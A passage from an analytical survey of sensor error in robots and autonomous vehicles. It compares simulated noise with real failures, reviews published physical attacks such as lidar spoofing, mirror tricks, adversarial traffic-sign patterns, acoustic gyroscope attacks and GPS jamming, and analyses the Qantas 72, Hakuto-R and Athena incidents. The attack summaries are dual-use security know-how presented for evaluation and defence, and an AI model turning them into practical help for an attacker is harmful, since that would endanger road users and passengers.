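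Even the stated strength of injected noise is hard to interpret. Benchmarks usually grade corruptions from level 1 to 5, but Becker and colleagues found that the same level can represent very different amounts of distortion, even within one benchmark. The levels of two widely used versions of "Gaussian blur" don't match, so calling a detector robust up to level 3 means little without naming the software that produced the blur.

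### Rare large errors

Engineers often measure a sensor's standard deviation and inject normally distributed noise to match. Suppose a range sensor's error has a standard deviation of 0.1 m on 99% of readings and 3 m on the other 1%, where the beam clips an edge or hits a mirror-like surface. The overall standard deviation is 0.32 m.

Normal noise with that standard deviation is three times too strong for an ordinary reading but produces far too few large errors. At 20 readings per second, the simulated sensor is wrong by more than 1.5 m about once in seven hours, while the real sensor is wrong by that much every eight seconds. Training on the simulated version could make a robot needlessly cautious on most readings and leave it unprepared for the large errors that might cause a crash.

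### Sensors that fail together

Suppose a car's camera and lidar each miss 1% of pedestrians. If a simulator injects the misses independently, both sensors miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters. But if all the misses happen in fog, which is present in 2% of encounters, each sensor misses half the pedestrians there. Even if the two sensors' misses are independent of each other within fog, both miss the same pedestrian once in 200 encounters, or 50 times as often.

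A simulation can include such joint failures only if someone has modelled how their common cause affects every sensor. Panwar and colleagues modelled fog's effect on cameras and lidar but left the radar data unaltered. They advise checking any result against real measurements before applying it to real fog.

Assuming that errors are independent can overstate risk as well as understate it. Wu and Yu (2025), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty*, describe a simulated robot that stacks objects on a table, using software that assigns a probability to relations such as "the cup is on the box". They calculate the chance that at least one relation is wrong by multiplying probabilities as if the errors were independent, and treat the result as an upper limit. That is reasonable for a plan that needs every relation to be right, because when errors cluster, more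 scenes have no errors at all. With redundant sensors, however, the main danger is that all of them are wrong together, which clustering makes more likely.

Wu and Yu acknowledge that their simulation treats errors in perception, physics and planning as independent. On a real table, a gripper might knock an object into an unusual position, which might then cause the camera to misread it.

### A cause missing from the simulator

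Some failures come from things no one thought to include, such as the terrain left out of simulations for a lunar landing. On the robot boat, the missing element was a proprietary microcontroller's limit on how quickly the motor signal can change. When the controller orders a thruster to switch from full reverse to full forward at once, the microcontroller spreads the change over about two seconds. Batista and colleagues found this limit by measuring the signal that reached the motors.

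They then trained two controllers in simulation, one with the limit and one without, and tested both on the water. The controller trained with the limit passed close enough to all 15 targets on its first approach. The one trained without it did so for 11, used about twice as much energy and swung from side to side, with 2.15 radians of unnecessary turning per run compared with 0.18 for the first.

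Both controllers had trained with random noise in the sensor readings and thruster commands, and with thruster strength varying by up to 10%. This training did not prepare the second controller for a delay, because random errors in a command average out over a few seconds, whereas the microcontroller delays every large change.

The researchers could reproduce the problem in simulation once its cause was known. When they added the limit to a second simulator, the controller trained without the limit also swung from side to side and reached 14 of 15 targets.

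### Synthetic corruptions and real bad weather

Artificial corruption might still help an engineer choose between models, even if its details are unrealistic. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, using models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on.

All the models were trained on Cityscapes, a set of images from German and neighbouring cities in ordinary weather. The researchers applied 15 standard corruptions to its validation images, using level 3 of 5 because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. They also tested the models on real images of similar scenes at night and in fog, rain and snow, from the ACDC dataset. They scored each model by the overlap between the predicted and true areas, averaged over the classes, and then calculated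 how closely the models' scores on the corrupted images correlated with their scores on the ACDC images.

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy "for relative analysis", meaning for comparing models. The overall correlation of 0.759 supports this conclusion, since the average synthetic score accounts for 58% of the variation in the real scores. The worst of a model's 15 scores was a slightly better predictor than the average, and two other accuracy measures gave similar results. A team with twenty candidate models could reasonably use synthetic corruptions to discard the weakest before collecting any real images.

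They also write that researchers no longer need to photograph such conditions, which seems inconsistent with their results for fog and night. The artificial fog is a pattern laid over a flat image, so it doesn't thicken with distance as real fog does. The standard brightness corruption makes images brighter, so it is an odd way to simulate night.

The weak correlations are also imprecise. The paper lists 26 combinations of network and backbone (the part that extracts image features) for this dataset. With this many models, the 95% confidence interval for the fog correlation of 0.349 runs from about −0.05 to 0.65, so the true correlation could be zero. Many of the models are close variants of one another, so they provide less information than 26 unrelated models would.

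### Why a good ranking doesn't give a failure rate

The overall correlation probably arises partly because better models tend to score higher on clean, corrupted and real foggy images alike, even if the corruption has little in common with fog. This may be why scores on artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than scores on artificial fog did, though Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that frost and fog may affect the models in similar ways. Comparing how much each model's score drops relative to its clean score would help separate the two explanations.

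A correlation also doesn't measure how much performance drops. Suppose three models score 70, 60 and 50 on corrupted images, and 40, 30 and 20 in real fog. The correlation is 1, but every model scores 30 points lower in fog than on the corrupted images. The correlation would also be 1 if the fog scores were 70, 69 and 68, and then the choice of model would hardly matter.

A manufacturer that has already chosen a model needs to know which conditions make it unsafe, and a comparison across models can't show this. A pixel score also doesn't directly predict collisions. A distant pedestrian covers perhaps a thousandth of an image, so missing one hardly changes the average score, but a car that misses that pedestrian for a full second may not be able to stop. The test was also open-loop.

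Recent lidar studies give some support to synthetic tests but also show their limits. *Towards Explicit Geometry-Reflectance Collaboration for Generalized LiDAR Segmentation in Adverse Weather* (2025) presents a method that beat the previous best on both artificially corrupted scans and scans from real bad weather. On the real scans, the overall improvement was 3.0 points, with gains from 0.5 points in rain to 2.6 in light fog. This is encouraging, but results from one method can't establish that synthetic and real performance correlate across methods. In *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (2026), models were more sensitive to geometric and sensor faults on one synthetic benchmark than on another. The paper attributes the difference to the underlying datasets, so a lidar model's apparent robustness depends partly on which recordings the researchers corrupted.

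### Training on artificial fog and snow

In Panwar and colleagues' experiment, training a detector on artificial fog recovered almost all of the performance that a clear-weather detector lost in the same fog. Mohamed and Huang (2026) tried a similar approach on real fog in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* and found no benefit.

One study trained detectors on 270,000 street images, either clear or with artificial fog that thickened with distance. It then tested the detectors on 1,140 images of real fog and measured average precision on a scale from 0 to 1. The detector trained on clear images scored 0.065, compared with 0.063 for the one trained on a single density of artificial fog and 0.059 for the one trained on a range of densities. All three scores are very low, partly because the real images came from different places and a different camera. A detector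 trained on about 800 of the real foggy images scored 0.255 on a held-out portion.

In 440 comparisons, 22 volunteers judged Mohamed and Huang's artificial fog more realistic than an older version 93% of the time. But when the researchers used each kind of fog for initial training and then continued with real images, the difference in detection scores was not statistically significant. How realistic injected fog looks to people therefore seems to be a poor test of how useful it is for training a detector.

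Initial training on artificial fog helped slightly in some runs. With the usual settings for the second stage, it lowered the final score from 0.255 to between 0.236 and 0.249. With a learning rate ten times as high, the score rose to between 0.257 and 0.267, and the older, less realistic fog gave the best result. Mohamed and Huang compared learning rates on the test images, so even this small gain may be overstated.

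The results for lidar in snow are more dramatic. Anand, Lohani and colleagues (*Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026) trained the same vehicle detector on different mixtures of simulated and real snow and tested it on 2,500 real snowy scans from Canada. One version of the simulated snow used only physical formulas, and the other used a neural network that had learned from real scans how strong the returning laser signal should be.

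| Training scans | Average precision for cars in real snow (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| 4,000 simulated, physical formulas only | 4.1 |
| 4,000 simulated, learned signal strength | 6.0 |
| 2,000 real | 29.6 |
| 2,000 real and 2,000 simulated, physical formulas only | 30.4 |
| 2,000 real and 2,000 simulated, learned signal strength | 37.7 |
| 4,000 real | 45.2 |

Unrealistic snow can't explain the whole gap between 4.1 and 45.2, because the simulated streets and vehicles also differed from the Canadian ones. The rows that mix real and simulated scans are more informative. Adding 2,000 scans simulated from formulas alone to the real ones raised the score by less than a point. Adding 2,000 simulated scans with signal strengths learned from real measurements raised it by 8 points, about half as much as adding 2,000 more real scans.

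Anand and colleagues report smaller gaps for rain, but they had no large labelled set of real rainy scans, so their rain test compares one simulation with another.

### A boat and a humanoid trained with noise

Controllers trained with injected noise can work on real robots. Batista and colleagues ran 210 simulated trials with the robot boat and repeated all 210 on the water. In most trials, the controller had trained with the thruster limit, and the software gave it a programmed target instead of a real bottle so that the researchers could control the perception error exactly. In the noisiest condition, they shifted the target's apparent position in the image by up to 50 pixels, five times the largest error they had seen in the field. The boat still reached all 15 targets and passed them at an average distance of 4 cm, the same as without noise.

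They conclude that more realistic detection noise would bring diminishing returns for this task. They are probably right about the boat, which can keep correcting its course until it reaches the bottle as its position errors shrink. But a car approaching an obstacle has to start braking while still far away, when an error in the estimated distance matters most. The noise was also easy to filter, because the software drew new noise twice a second and no test condition included a lasting offset in the image.

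With the real camera, the boat collected 35 of 40 bottles on its own. An operator had to steer it to the other five after wind pushed them out of the search area. The detector sometimes missed bottles in glare or at long range, and the software did not keep track of bottles after they left the camera's view. The pixel-noise tests included neither drifting bottles nor missed detections. All of the camera trials took place on one day in similar weather, so the result is little evidence of how the boat would perform in rain or rough water.

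*CAP* (2026) trained a humanoid robot with more varied errors. The robot's forward-facing depth camera measures the distance to the ground and obstacles. In simulation, the training added random scatter, invalid pixels, blocked patches, blocked image edges and complete camera failures. Many of these errors persisted, so an edge could stay blocked for several seconds and a depth offset could last for a whole run. Part of the network learned to reconstruct the clean depth image from the corrupted one.

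In heavily corrupted simulations, the robot trained with this noise crossed its obstacles in 97.9% of runs, compared with 89.2% for a version trained without it. With a clean camera, both versions succeeded 99.6% of the time. Noise training alone was not enough, since a different design that did not reconstruct the depth image was trained on the same noise and succeeded in only 47.6% of the heavily corrupted runs.

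The real robot had five attempts at each of four courses in each condition.

| Real camera | Stairs | Platform | Gap | Mixed course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Partly covered | 5/5 | 4/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Fully covered | 5/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |

The policy coped well with partial blockage, which resembles one of the errors it had trained on. It also walked outdoors through vegetation that caused errors absent from the simulator, but the researchers report no success rate for these walks. With only five attempts per course, even a perfect result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45% at 95% confidence. The researchers also didn't run the version without noise training on the real robot, so the hardware trials can't measure how much the noise training contributed.

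The bottom row mainly reflects a limit on sensing. A robot with a covered camera can feel its way up stairs but cannot measure the far side of a gap. Better software could not recover that information, though it might stop the robot before the edge. The test counted only crossings, so stopping earned no credit.

### Fitting the errors to real data

Engineers can record a robot's real errors and reproduce them in simulation instead of guessing at the noise. This was done for Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich that beat three human champions in 2022. Its developers used motion capture to measure the drone's true position in flight, then compared this with the drone's own estimates and with the motion their simulator predicted. They fitted statistical models to both sets of differences and continued training in simulation with those errors included. The models captured how the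 errors depended on the drone's state, which ordinary injected noise leaves out. However, they described only one drone on one track, and the drone's vision system depended on surroundings that looked much as they had in training.

The measured thruster limit on the boat and the learned signal strengths for snow both come from recorded data. A model fitted to such data covers only the conditions in the recordings, so a drone that has flown only in steady indoor light provides no data on sun glare.

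Software that passes on its uncertainty also depends on being tested with realistic errors. Wu and Yu checked their robot's confidence scores on simulated images and found an average gap of about 7 percentage points between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Their planner takes a closer look when confidence falls below a threshold, which worked best at about 70%. If the software were 80% confident about shiny objects on a real table but right only half the time, the robot would act without a second look in many of the cases that need one.

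Wu and Yu warn that confidence scores may become inaccurate under errors that their simulator omits, including depth noise that grows with distance, motion blur, exposure changes, and calibration faults that bias every reading. Their mathematical guarantee that the planner will gather enough information assumes accurate scores, so it may also fail under these errors.

### What simulation can be trusted for

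Simulation is most reliable for testing software logic. Batista and colleagues checked their boat's search routine on 100 simulated targets in a 25-minute run, a test that would have been hard to repeat on the water. If a robot collides in simulation under errors that its real sensors produce, engineers have found a weakness worth fixing. Success in simulation is weaker evidence, because the simulation may leave out the errors that would cause a collision. Some simulated failures are false alarms, for example when the injected noise is far stronger than anything the sensor would produce.

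Simulation can also predict the effect of a change when engineers have measured its cause. Across the boat's 14 test conditions, the average final distance in simulation was within 5 cm of the field result, and the success rate was identical in 11. Simulation predicted energy use less accurately. With a payload, a slightly weakened thruster and mild image noise, the real boat used 18% more energy than the simulated one.

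Replaying recorded sensor errors in their original order preserves correlations over time and between sensors that independent noise lacks. But a recording can't include the errors that a different manoeuvre would have caused, so engineers still need real closed-loop trials. They also need enough trials to estimate how often the robot will fail. For example, 15 successes out of 15 in one boat condition are still consistent with a true failure rate as high as 18% at 95% confidence.

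## Physical tests and field records of sensor attacks

Zhuo and colleagues found that changing each pixel by one brightness level did as much damage as strong random noise, but they edited the image files directly. An attacker without access to a car's computer has to change something outside the car, and the effect of that change has to persist through the car's sensors and software to reach the brakes.

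A printed pattern covers only a sixteenth as many pixels at 40 m as at 10 m. The viewing angle distorts it, sunlight changes its colours, and the car's motion blurs it. The sensor's electronics may reject a false signal, and the tracker may ignore an error that lasts only a frame or two. Hardware tests can include all of these effects, but many tests that researchers call physical include only some. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), researchers used a phone in a car moving at about 7 km/h to film a pedestrian wearing a printed pattern. This tested the pattern under real light and at changing distances, but did not test the car's own camera, tracker or brakes.

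### False and missing lidar points

A lidar measures distance by timing the echo of a laser pulse, and each nanosecond of delay corresponds to 15 cm. Stray pulses of the right wavelength can therefore create false points or mask real echoes.

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, studied nine lidars. In the output of an older model, the VLP-16, they placed more than 6,000 false points in a chosen shape, enough to imitate a nearby car. Most earlier research had tested only this model, and it was the only one of the seven lidars compared in this test on which an attacker could control the shape of the false points.

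Two features of newer lidars make spoofing harder, although manufacturers introduced both to stop lidars from interfering with one another. Some lidars vary when they fire, so an attacker can't predict how far away a false point will appear. Others send pulses in a coded pattern, called a fingerprint, and reject echoes that don't match it.

Sato and colleagues used their measurements to simulate the effect on object detectors. Five detectors trained on the same data reported a false car in 80% to 100% of cases when firing times were predictable. Random firing times reduced their average rates to between 16% and 34%. But one of these designs still reported every false car when trained on a different dataset, because it could recognise a vehicle from as few as ten points. The same sensitivity made it harder to hide a real car from that detector.

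Lidar fingerprinting prevented collisions with a stationary car in a driving simulation at 40 km/h. Vehicles without it hit the car in every run when the attack began at least 18 m away. A vehicle with fingerprinting never hit the car in ten runs at each of seven distances, even though the attack could hide the car from the detector up to 32% of the time, probably because the vehicle's tracker kept following the car when the detector missed it.

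By 2025 the same research group had overcome this protection with an attack that hid a real parked car from the same fingerprinting lidar for 15 seconds, with a success rate of 98%. The attack needs better equipment and some knowledge of the lidar's timing. A more complex fingerprint would be harder to defeat, but it would need more pulses per measurement, and eye-safety limits on laser power would require each pulse to be weaker. The researchers estimate that using four pulses instead of one would halve the lidar's range. The chip in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) instead changes its settings unpredictably for every shot.

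### A pedestrian hidden from a car at 60 km/h

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues describe the strongest road test in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented in February 2025. A person drove a car with a roof-mounted lidar towards a pedestrian standing 2 m to the side of the lane, while a roadside device tracked the lidar from up to 110 m away. The researchers made four runs at each of six speeds. The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian at 60 km/h, with and without the attack.

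| Distance to the pedestrian | Random-timing lidar, no attack | Random-timing lidar, attack | Fingerprinting lidar, no attack | Fingerprinting lidar, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The attack clearly caused the misses for the lidar with random firing times. They continued until the car was about 20 m away, which is its braking distance at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time.

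The results for the fingerprinting lidar are harder to interpret. At 20 to 30 m, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack, so the 50% "success rate" at that range is not evidence that the attack worked. Beyond 40 m, the attack had a large effect. A car at 60 km/h takes 1.2 seconds to go from 40 m to 20 m from the pedestrian, and the test can't show whether a self-driving car would have used that time to stop.

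In a separate closed-loop test, Sato and colleagues attacked a small research vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The vehicle stopped 7 m before an inflatable car when there was no attack, but drove into it at up to 5 km/h under attack. In another run, at 15 km/h, it stopped for a wall that didn't exist and stayed there as long as the attack continued.

These runs show that an attack can affect a vehicle's motion, but the vehicle was slow and carried an older lidar with neither protective feature. The newer lidars were on the human-driven car. The researchers think a fast self-driving vehicle would very likely crash too, which is plausible, but they did not test one, nor did they test a commercial robotaxi. They acknowledge that robotaxi companies may have their own countermeasures.

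While such an attack lasts, the lidar's output contains almost no information about the pedestrian, so software that uses only this output can't locate them. But the attack also fills part of the scan with randomly scattered points, which Sato and colleagues say should be easy to recognise. A car that detected these points could slow down and might avoid a crash even without locating the pedestrian. However, if the perception software passes on only a list of detected objects, the planner receives the same empty list whether the road is clear or the sensor is blinded.

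A jammed lidar may also retain some information about the points missing from its output. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) proposes recovering those points from the full light signal, which a lidar normally reduces to a few distances. According to the paper, existing protective features are not enough to prevent missed pedestrians.

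### Mirrors and false positions

Random timing and fingerprints are meant to reject light from other sources, so they should do little against a mirror, which returns the lidar's own pulses. The lidar calculates positions as if each pulse travelled in a straight line, so it places the reflected object behind the mirror. A mirror can also deflect pulses away from a real object, which then disappears from the scan.

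In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) report that ordinary mirrors placed outdoors made a modern lidar detect false obstacles, which caused emergency braking in a test vehicle running Autoware. The tests took place at low speed in dry weather, so they don't show what would happen in fast traffic. Windows, wet roads and glossy cars also reflect laser pulses this way, so engineers have a reason to fix the weakness even if they don't expect an attack.

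False lidar points can also mislead a robot about its position, which it often estimates by matching each scan with earlier ones. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) demonstrates this on a real robot during long-distance travel. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) presents a version of the attack that depends less on the surroundings. According to the paper, this version may be less effective against newer lidars with random timing or fingerprints.

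### Traffic signs and four production cars

Camera attacks have a long record of success on research models. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether these attacks also work on commercial cars. They drove four car models from 2023 and 2024 past stop signs and speed-limit signs covered with patterns from three published attacks. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

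Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, which gave five combinations of car and sign. The researchers made two versions of each attack, using different research models, and tested every combination three times.

| Attack | Success on unfamiliar research models, according to its original paper | Combinations that fooled a production car |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
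| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Only two of the 30 combinations tested had any effect, and both affected the same production car's recognition of stop signs. The attack with the worst published results fooled that car in all three runs, while the attack with the best published results never fooled a production car.

Wang and colleagues suggest that part of the explanation is how the cars store signs in memory. They showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory.

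With this kind of memory, an attack hides a sign only if it succeeds every time the system could otherwise recognise the sign. If the car has ten independent chances to recognise the sign and the attack works 90% of the time, the probability of hiding it throughout is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. When the researchers applied a similar rule to earlier attacks, some with reported success rates of about 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even though the attacker knew the model's parameters.

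Remembering signs makes real ones harder to hide, but it also means a false sign has to fool the car only once. If each of ten looks has a 10% chance of producing a false detection, the car has a 65% chance of remembering a sign that isn't there. Memory also works better for signs than for pedestrians, who may have moved by the time the car arrives.

However, memory can't fully explain the results. The one car without memory also resisted every attack, and the car that failed had it. Stored maps can't have helped either, because the signs were set up temporarily on the roof of a car park. The cars' detection software may differ from the research models in ways that matter, but the researchers couldn't inspect it.

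The cars' resistance is evidence against assuming that an attack on a research model will work on a commercial car, but the test was limited. Three failures out of three are consistent with a true attack success rate of up to 63% at 95% confidence. At the test speed of 5 mph, a car takes 22 seconds to cover the last 50 m before a sign, compared with 3.6 seconds at 50 km/h, so the cars had far more time to recognise the signs than they would at ordinary road speeds. The attackers also had no access to the cars' software, and nobody measured whether missing a sign changed how a car drove.

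*Beyond Crash* (2026) measured a vehicle's response to patterns on a phone screen. The test vehicle should have driven straight throughout, but its steering followed the sequence of patterns in every run in two settings. This is stronger evidence of an effect on motion than a changed dashboard display. It doesn't show that the same patterns would steer a production car, especially since the attack was designed for particular driving models.

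### Drone gyroscopes and sound

A drone measures its rotation with gyroscopes many times a second to stay level. Many gyroscopes contain tiny vibrating parts that sound at the right pitch can disturb. In 2015 researchers at the Korean university KAIST tested 15 types of gyroscope and found that sound disrupted seven. They then attacked two drones that contained vulnerable types. One lost control and crashed in all 20 trials, but the other did not.

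Even in this early work, some robots with vulnerable sensors were not vulnerable to attack. The result is more than a decade old, so it can't show how many current drones have the same weakness.

### Satellite navigation in aviation

Unlike the attacks above, interference with satellite navigation affects vehicles in service every day. Jamming drowns out the satellites' signals, so a receiver can no longer calculate its position. Spoofing replaces them with false signals, so the receiver may calculate a wrong position. GPS is easy to disrupt because its signals are very weak after travelling more than 20,000 km.

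Latvia's air traffic service recorded 26 cases of GPS interference in the country's airspace in 2022, 342 in 2023, 820 in 2024 and 1,276 in 2025, according to Jauns.lv's *Janvārī ievērojami sarucis GPS traucējumu skaits Latvijas gaisa telpā* (2026). The service says the interference is probably connected with Russia's war in Ukraine.

Latvia had 73 reported cases of GPS interference in its airspace in January 2026, down from 176 a year earlier. bb.lv's *В Латвии сообщили о сотнях GPS-помех в небе* (2026) gives a total of 379 for January to April, only 5% fewer than in the same months of 2025. Subtracting the January and April figures leaves 223 cases for February and March, about twice as many as a year earlier.

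Worldwide figures depend heavily on what people count. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) recorded 36,253 interference events from January 2023 to September 2024, or about 1,700 a month. A separate working group estimated that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in one month, as EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* reported in November 2026. These figures can't show a trend because the first counts recorded events and the second estimates affected flights. Hunt's *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (2026) cites a current estimate of about 900 affected flights a day from Benoit Figuet, a researcher who runs a tracking service.

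GPS interference also occurs beyond the edges of war zones. On 9 November 2026, suspected jamming affected dozens of aircraft in and around Dutch airspace (Noëth, 2026, *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands*).

### What aircraft did with the false positions

A ground proximity warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain. Hunt describes how false GPS signals have triggered warnings to pull up when aircraft were at a safe altitude. Cockpit maps have shown aircraft miles from their true path, and aircraft waiting to take off have appeared to be away from the runway. The errors can also affect clocks and weather radar, which use GPS too.

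Here a GPS receiver passes a false point estimate to several systems that treat it as true. The aircraft often carries enough information to detect the error. Inertial sensors track its motion without any radio signal, and those on airliners typically drift by only about a mile each hour, so they would clearly conflict with a GPS position that jumped several miles in a few seconds. A slow, steady shift would be much harder to detect.

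For now, pilots do much of this checking. Some switch off the terrain alarm, disconnect clocks from GPS and navigate with ground-based radio beacons. Latvia's civil aviation agency says the interference does not endanger flights because aircraft have several navigation systems. That is a reasonable claim about navigation, but Ron Hay, president of an international pilots' association, fears that repeated false alarms will make crews stop trusting warnings they may one day need. A small delivery drone may have no accurate inertial backup and no pilot to notice the error.

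Aviation has effective backups, but false positions still reach safety systems in the cockpit. This also complicates the claim in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, that industry practice against attacks on GPS, radar and lidar is relatively mature. In November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office said in *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* that the aviation regulator needed to do more to prevent attacks on aviation communications.

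Armed forces aim most of this interference at drones and other military targets, and civilian aircraft fly through the same signals. The interference is deliberate, but it isn't timed to make an airliner crash, so the fact that airliners have coped with it is weak evidence that they would cope with a targeted attack.

### Cameras and lidars in service

The evidence on lasers aimed at lidars, mirrors and printed patterns comes from researchers' own tests. These tests provide no equivalent of the Latvian or ICAO counts, so they can't show how often anyone attacks cameras or lidars on working robots. A lack of reports would also be hard to interpret, because people can't see an infrared laser, and an investigator who finds that a car failed to detect a pedestrian may have no reason to suspect a laser. Pilots, by contrast, notice when their map jumps and can report it.

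In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised Waymo and Cruise robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The cars stopped safely but blocked the street. The protesters needed no knowledge of the software, which suggests that an attacker who only wants to stop a robot has little reason to build a laser system.

### From a success rate to a risk

A laboratory success rate applies only when the attacker has the equipment, a suitable location and a vulnerable target. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on autonomous vehicles, finds that hiding an object from the lidar leads to a collision only if the attack continues with few interruptions while the vehicle is close to the object, and the vehicle relies more on its lidar than on its other sensors. An attack that hides a pedestrian from a lidar detector 96% of the time can therefore cause collisions much less often in a vehicle whose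 cameras and radar still detect the pedestrian.

Attack success rates in the laboratory can also understate the danger. Researchers avoid public roads and high speeds, while an attacker can choose the place, practise on the same model of car and try again after a failure. Cars with the same software may share a weakness, so an attack that works on one could work on thousands.

How often people will attempt sensor attacks remains unknown and is hard to predict from past records. Latvia recorded about 26 cases of GPS interference in 2022, and by 2025 the annual number was 49 times as high.

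## Accident and defect investigations

Accident investigators can sometimes recover the exact reading a robot's software received, the rule it applied and the command that followed. The causes of these accidents fall into four groups: a bad reading that the software accepted, a good reading that it rejected, degraded sensing that it did not detect, and a poor decision despite adequate sensing. Some accidents belong to more than one group, and manufacturers have published too little about several recent ones to classify them with confidence.

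### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched nose down at 37,000 feet. The nose-down command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. It injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011).

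The flight computers had reacted to a false angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. Too large an angle can stall an aircraft, and lowering the nose reduces it. Three separate units supplied this angle. Two worked normally throughout the flight, but two minutes earlier unit 1 had begun to send spikes marked as valid data. The investigators concluded that its processor was probably attaching the label of one quantity to the value of another. They never established what triggered this.

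The computers normally used the average of units 1 and 2 and compared all three for consistency. If unit 1 or 2 suddenly differed from the other two, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked very well for a single spike but failed when unit 1 sent a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the computers stopped using the stored value.

Suppose the true angle is 2° and the spike reads 50°. The average of units 1 and 2 is 26°, which would warrant an urgent pitch-down, while the median of all three is still 2°. The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues shows that three sensors measuring the same quantity are enough to correct for one faulty sensor, so better software could have prevented this accident with the sensors already on board.

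Airbus kept the average of units 1 and 2 but removed the 1.2-second memory. The new software also checks whether each unit's values are consistent or oscillating and rejects a faulty unit for the rest of the flight (ATSB, 2011).

The designers reviewed, simulated and tested the system in 1991 and 1992 but missed the weakness because they had not fully considered frequent spikes. The system would have passed a test with one spike at a time. In service, the data fault occurred three times in more than 128 million hours of the units' operation, and it caused a pitch-down only once in over 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft. Given one event in 28 million hours, the true rate could be as high as about one in 6 million hours at 95% confidence. The ATSB found that the record was within the range that certification rules allowed for an event of this severity.

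### Hakuto-R Mission 1

In April 2023 the Japanese company ispace lost a lunar lander because the lander's software rejected a correct altitude reading. The lander calculated its altitude from inertial sensors and compared the result with a laser rangefinder. The two agreed until the lander crossed the rim of Atlas Crater, where the ground drops by about 3 km and the measured altitude rose sharply. According to ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023), the software classified the jump as a sensor fault and ignored the rangefinder from then on.

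The lander then completed its planned deceleration and reached a speed of less than 1 m/s at a calculated altitude of zero. Its actual altitude was about 5 km, and descending that far at that speed would have taken at least 83 minutes. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of propellant and fell.

SpaceNews quotes ispace's chief technology officer, Ryo Ujiie, as saying that the company added the filter to make the control system "more robust against a sensor hardware failure". However, after completing its critical design review in February 2021, ispace changed the landing site, which had originally been a plain with few craters. The company found that its landing simulations had not adequately included the terrain on the new route.

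The same rule could suit one site and fail at the other because the likely cause of a jump in the readings depends on the terrain. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that a fault makes the rangefinder reading jump by 3 km. Over a flat plain, such a jump almost certainly means that the sensor has failed. On a route over a 3 km cliff, a working rangefinder always shows the jump, so the odds are about 1,000 to 1 that the reading is correct. To distinguish a fault from a cliff, the software needed a terrain map, or at least a way to revise its initial classification. Later readings would probably have helped, since those from a working rangefinder would have kept changing smoothly as the lander descended. Minutes of further descent after the estimated altitude reached zero should also have counted against the inertial estimate, although by then the lander might not have had enough fuel left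 to land.

Permanently rejecting a sensor after odd readings is much safer when an independent measurement remains. Airbus's remedy does this, as ispace's lander did by mistake, but an A330 that rejects one unit still has two others measuring the same angle. Once the lander's software had rejected the rangefinder, its altitude estimate depended on inertial sensors, which measure the lander's motion and cannot detect a drop in the ground below.

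### Athena

Intuitive Machines' Athena landed about 160 km from the Moon's south pole on 6 March 2025 and fell on its side. *Here's why the private Athena lunar lander toppled over on the moon* (Wall, 2025) quotes the company's chief executive, Steve Altemus, on three causes. Noise and distortion prevented accurate altitude readings in the final descent. Dim light and long shadows from the low sun made precise landing harder. The navigation software also had trouble recognising craters, because its reference images came from a spacecraft orbiting at 100 km and did not show how the craters would look from lower down in polar light.

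The altimeter gave bad readings. The camera problem is harder to classify because the images may have accurately shown a scene that the software was not prepared for. Both lighting problems arose from the same low sun, so errors in camera navigation could persist throughout the approach instead of averaging out.

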